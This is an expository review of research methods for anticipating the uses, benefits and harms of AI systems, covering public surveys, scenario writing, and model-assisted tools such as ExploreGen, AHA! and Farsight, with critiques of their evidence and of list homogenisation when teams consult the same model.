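Suppose the team behind the dubbing model has listed 20 uses. A second team of engineers also names 20, but only 6 are new. A panel of pensioners names 12, of which 9 are new, so its list is more useful to the developer despite being shorter. A panel helps only if it understands what the model can do, since otherwise many of the uses it names may be impossible.

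### What 295 members of the public named

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States about possible uses of AI. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and sought equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups. The survey was in English and online, so it probably missed the people least comfortable with technology.

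The survey described two imaginary systems. "Tech-X" resembled the AI of the time, which could hold a conversation, write code and make pictures. "Tech-X 10" was a version from five to ten years later, with expert knowledge and connections to other devices. Participants listed tasks for each system, then chose the one they thought AI would change most. For that task, they described the benefits, the harm if somebody misused the system, and the harm if it worked badly. They also said who would be most affected and rated the size of each effect. They then described the harms and benefits if nobody ever used AI for the task, and said whether developers should go ahead with the use.

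On average, people named 3.5 uses for Tech-X and 3.4 for Tech-X 10. The researchers classed 46% of the Tech-X uses as related to personal life and 5% as related to work. One person wanted help planning meals that suited the whole family, and another wanted abstract art made from a picture of their dog. Uses that addressed problems in society, such as climate change, made up 0.3% of the uses for Tech-X and 8.7% of those for Tech-X 10.

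Mun and colleagues contrast these answers with the AI industry's focus on business productivity. The answers also resemble how people later used ChatGPT, since by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. But ChatGPT was already popular when the survey ran, so some participants were probably describing what they or their friends already did.

When asked about misuse, 35% of participants mentioned social or psychological effects, such as manipulation and damage to mental health. Compared with published expert lists, the participants' answers included more about losing trust in institutions and stalled progress, and less about environmental harm and data labelers' working conditions. This suggests the public would add something to an expert list. However, no experts took the same survey, so nobody can calculate how much the two groups' answers overlap. GPT-4 sorted about three-quarters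 of the answers into categories that the researchers had drawn up from the rest, and it may have put some unusual ideas under familiar headings.

### The world without the use

Few lists of uses cover what would happen if nobody developed them. One participant wrote that without AI, immigrants would find it harder to get translation support, but more people would try to learn the local language. 43% of participants thought that going without AI would help people grow, for example by learning skills or relying more on each other. About 17% saw no harm in going without it, and 11% saw no benefit.

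These answers can help a developer estimate a model's marginal benefit, because they describe what people would do without the model. A translation model provides less benefit if many of its users would otherwise have learned the language than if they would have gone without medical care.

At the start, 86% of participants said that Tech-X should exist and 85% said that Tech-X 10 should. Asked at the end about the use they had chosen, 83% thought developers should go ahead with it. The first two questions were about a whole technology and the last was about a single use, so the small difference doesn't show that the exercise changed anyone's mind.

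People's ratings of the harm of not developing a use predicted their final answer best. The coefficient was 0.27, compared with 0.16 for the benefits of developing it. Neither kind of harm from developing it had a statistically significant effect. Mun and colleagues conclude that asking about the world without a use gives more insight into people's opinions. But these questions came just before people gave their final answer, so they may have been freshest in people's minds. General attitudes probably mattered too. More than half of those who opposed their chosen use had also said that Tech-X shouldn't exist, compared with 14% of all participants. Someone who dislikes AI may rate all its benefits low, as the affect heuristic would predict.

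### Stories instead of entries

In scenario writing, participants write short stories that show who does what to whom, which is missing from a survey answer such as "misinformation". In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write about how generative AI could harm the news. They compared the harms each group described. The stories only have to be plausible, since the method isn't meant to predict the future.

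To write such a story, a participant has to invent a person with a motive and work out what happens next. This makes it hard to describe an act without saying who would do it, a common weakness of use lists. But readers may think a harm is more likely once they have pictured it. A developer who used this method would also need stories about benefits, which this study didn't collect.

Researchers have since had language models write the stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) prompts a model for stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, with no solution or moral at the end. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), the model then rewrites its story as if a new law had passed, such as one requiring news publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-written articles. Comparing the two versions could show where a safeguard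 would fail. But the researchers specify the type of harm in the prompt, so the method adds detail to known types of harm and is unlikely to reveal new ones.

### ExploreGen: 138 uses of facial recognition

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to generate uses for a technology that the user names. The prompt assigns the model the role of a senior specialist and includes five worked examples. It also gives the model 46 areas to cover, such as education and social media, most of which come from the European Union's AI Act. For each use, the model lists the area, the purpose, the capability involved, who would run the system and who would be subject to it. It then labels the use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, with a reason. A second prompt sorts the uses by risk level under the AI Act.

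For facial recognition, this produced 138 uses, an average of three per area. The model labelled eight of them unlikely, including detecting plant diseases. A panel of 25 AI developers and compliance experts evaluated the output. Each of the other 130 uses seemed realistic to most of the panelists who rated it. Many of the uses were new to the panel, and developers said more than half were uses they rarely came across.

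Herdel and colleagues had separately found 75 uses in 97 research articles. The model's list covered 72 of these (96%), although the researchers counted entries as a match even if one was more general than the other. One of the three uses missing from the list was glasses that display the names and social media activity of people the wearer meets. This omission is important because a stalker could also use the glasses.

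A high match with published research is good for completeness, but it also means the model mostly repeated what people had already written. The researchers searched 3 million papers and found no discussion of 16 of the 138 uses. By my count, 11 of those 16 involve checking identity or the right to enter, for example at an embassy or an energy plant. Controlling access was already the use the papers discussed most. Some of these variants still deserve their own entry, because wrongly rejecting an asylum seeker's identity could do far more harm than locking an employee out of a building.

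Nobody in the study listed uses without the model, so the study doesn't show how much the model added to what people would have thought of on their own.

### AHA!: unfinished stories for people and GPT-3

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid to look for harms. The user describes a system, such as one that screens job applicants, and lists ways it could go wrong. GPT-3 suggests who might be affected, such as the applicant and their family. Each combination of a person and a failure becomes an unfinished story. In one, the reader is an applicant whom the system wrongly judged unqualified, and has to complete the sentence "you may be harmed because". Paid online workers completed each story three times, and so did GPT-3.

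The researchers tried this on five systems and collected 4,113 answers, only 7% of which were meaningless. They sorted the answers into more than 50 kinds of harm and counted how many kinds came up for each affected group. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

| System | Workers | GPT-3 | Both together | Named by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring staff messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 8.6 |
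| Moderating online content | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 8.4 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 5.6 |

For hiring, GPT-3's output included about three-quarters of the kinds of harm that the workers named, so combining the two sources added relatively little. For disease diagnosis, it included only about 60%.

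Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-3 together produce a more diverse list than either does alone. But the combined list draws on six answers per story instead of three. Three more answers from the workers would also have added some kinds of harm, and the researchers didn't measure how many. There is better evidence that the two sources tended to name different harms. Overall, GPT-3 gave more examples of poor service and lost opportunities, while the workers gave more of legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotyping.

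In a pilot, when a story didn't say what would be done with the system's output, both the workers and GPT-3 described problematic uses of the system instead of the consequences of an error. The researchers fixed this by adding the missing detail, but leaving it out may help a developer find misuses for a use list.

### Farsight: what people can do afterwards

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who make AI applications by writing prompts. The tool uses the developer's prompt to find news reports about similar applications that went wrong. A language model then generates possible intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses, along with the people each could affect and how it could harm them. These appear in a branching diagram that the developer can edit.

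In a trial at Google, 42 people first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. Each then used Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined existing methods to examine a second application, before listing the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Compared with their first list, people who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.1 fewer.

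The tools also led more people to start with who would use the software and why, whereas at first most had started with ways it could fail. For a toxic comment detector, Farsight suggested that hate groups could use it to find recruits. One participant combined this with another suggestion and realised that moderators could receive death threats.

Seven raters scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and neither score changed significantly. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that people listed more harms of the same quality. But agreement between the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, the trial could easily have missed a real change in quality.

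### Teams with and without a newer model

More recent systems are also used mostly to find harms. *ECHO* (2025) gives people and language models stories about biased systems. *AI LEGO* (Wu et al., 2025) uses a model to help staff who aren't developers think of people a product might affect.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes a test that also covered benefits. In ten workshops, 54 people considered either a companion chatbot or a medical system for allocating kidneys. Some teams could ask GPT-4.1 for hints, related ideas and real incidents, while others worked without it. Most teams used either the futures wheel or empathy mapping, in which people imagine what a particular person sees, thinks and feels.

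| System and type of entry | Teams with AI | Teams without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot: ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 |
| Kidney system: benefits | 33 | 27 |
| Kidney system: risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney system: ways to reduce risks | 59 | 29 |

The teams with AI listed 48% more entries in total for the chatbot and 41% more for the kidney system. Govers and colleagues give 22% for the kidney system, which matches the increase in benefits alone. Raters also judged the chatbot entries more plausible and more likely when teams had AI, but found little improvement in the kidney system entries.

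The chatbot teams working without AI listed almost three times as many risks as benefits. Teams working with AI listed more than twice as many benefits but only 20% more risks. If this is typical, using a model could make a list less weighted toward risks. But there were only ten teams, so one talkative team could account for much of the difference, and the instructions had stressed risks.

These workshops took place in the summer of 2025. Models have improved so much since then that the poor result for the kidney system may be out of date.

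### When everyone asks the same model

A language model can make each team's list of uses longer while making the teams' lists more alike. The best-known controlled evidence comes from a study of fiction writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled each other more than the stories written without them.

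Suppose five teams each list 20 uses without help. They all name the same 8, and each has 12 that no other team has, so together they have

8 + 5 × 12 = 68

Now suppose they all consult the same model. Each team lists 26 uses, but 18 are the same for everyone and only 8 are its own. Together they have

18 + 5 × 8 = 58

Each team's list is longer, but together the teams have found fewer uses. The greater overlap would also mislead anyone estimating how many uses are missing. Comparing two of the unaided lists gives an estimated total of 50 uses (20 × 20 / 8), while comparing two of the assisted lists gives about 38 (26 × 26 / 18), so the assisted lists would look more complete even though the teams had searched more narrowly.

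Nobody seems to have run this experiment with use lists. Govers and colleagues found that entries from teams with AI were about as unusual on average as those from teams without it, and see this as a sign of diversity. But their raters scored each entry separately, so two teams could have written the same unusual entry without lowering the average. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, which would have limited any tendency for it to make different teams' entries alike.

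The simplest precaution is for people to write their own lists before anyone consults the model. The developer can then treat the model's answers as one more panel and count the uses they add. Several workshop participants preferred this order anyway. In earlier workshops, other participants had tried a version of the tool that offered ideas unprompted, and some found it intrusive or patronising.

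Changing a model's training data may also help. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that biases in this data affect which harms a model suggests. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* fine-tunes models on harms from news coverage to bring in a wider range. It evaluates the results on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility, but a harm can score well on all four and still be trivial or already widely recognized.

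### More to read, and less reason to think

AHA! produced 4,113 answers, or about 820 per system. At a minute each, the answers for one system would take almost 14 hours to read. Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, all of whom found sensible harms they didn't think they would have come up with, such as stress among content moderators. But some worried that the tool replaced thinking of harms with sorting through them. One specialist pointed out that some of the emotional harm came from applying for jobs in general. A marginal-risk estimate would leave that harm out, but only if someone noticed that the system didn't cause it.

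Other interviewees feared that teams would paste in the model's answers and stop thinking for themselves. Farsight's results are mildly reassuring, since people still listed more harms after they stopped using the tool. But this was within the same session, and nobody tested whether the habit lasted. In the workshops, one participant noticed that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short, as it would be for many teams using the tool before a launch.

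None of these studies followed a list through to a release decision. Farsight's trial and the workshops showed that people produce more entries with a tool, but only the workshops found that the entries were also better, and mainly for the chatbot. Mun and colleagues asked people to judge each use, but those people had no power to act on their judgments. One Farsight participant came closest to changing a decision, saying they would reconsider whether the application was worth developing.

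Two of the specialists who saw AHA! described how they would use it to influence a decision. One would show colleagues a "long laundry list" of harms to convince them to worry, and another imagined telling an executive about 700 legal issues to get a bigger budget. This might well work, because splitting a harm into many entries makes it seem more likely. But a model can now produce hundreds of entries for either side in minutes, so the length of a list is weak evidence of how dangerous a system is. A developer that asks a model for harms should also ask it for benefits, using the same grid of people and situations.
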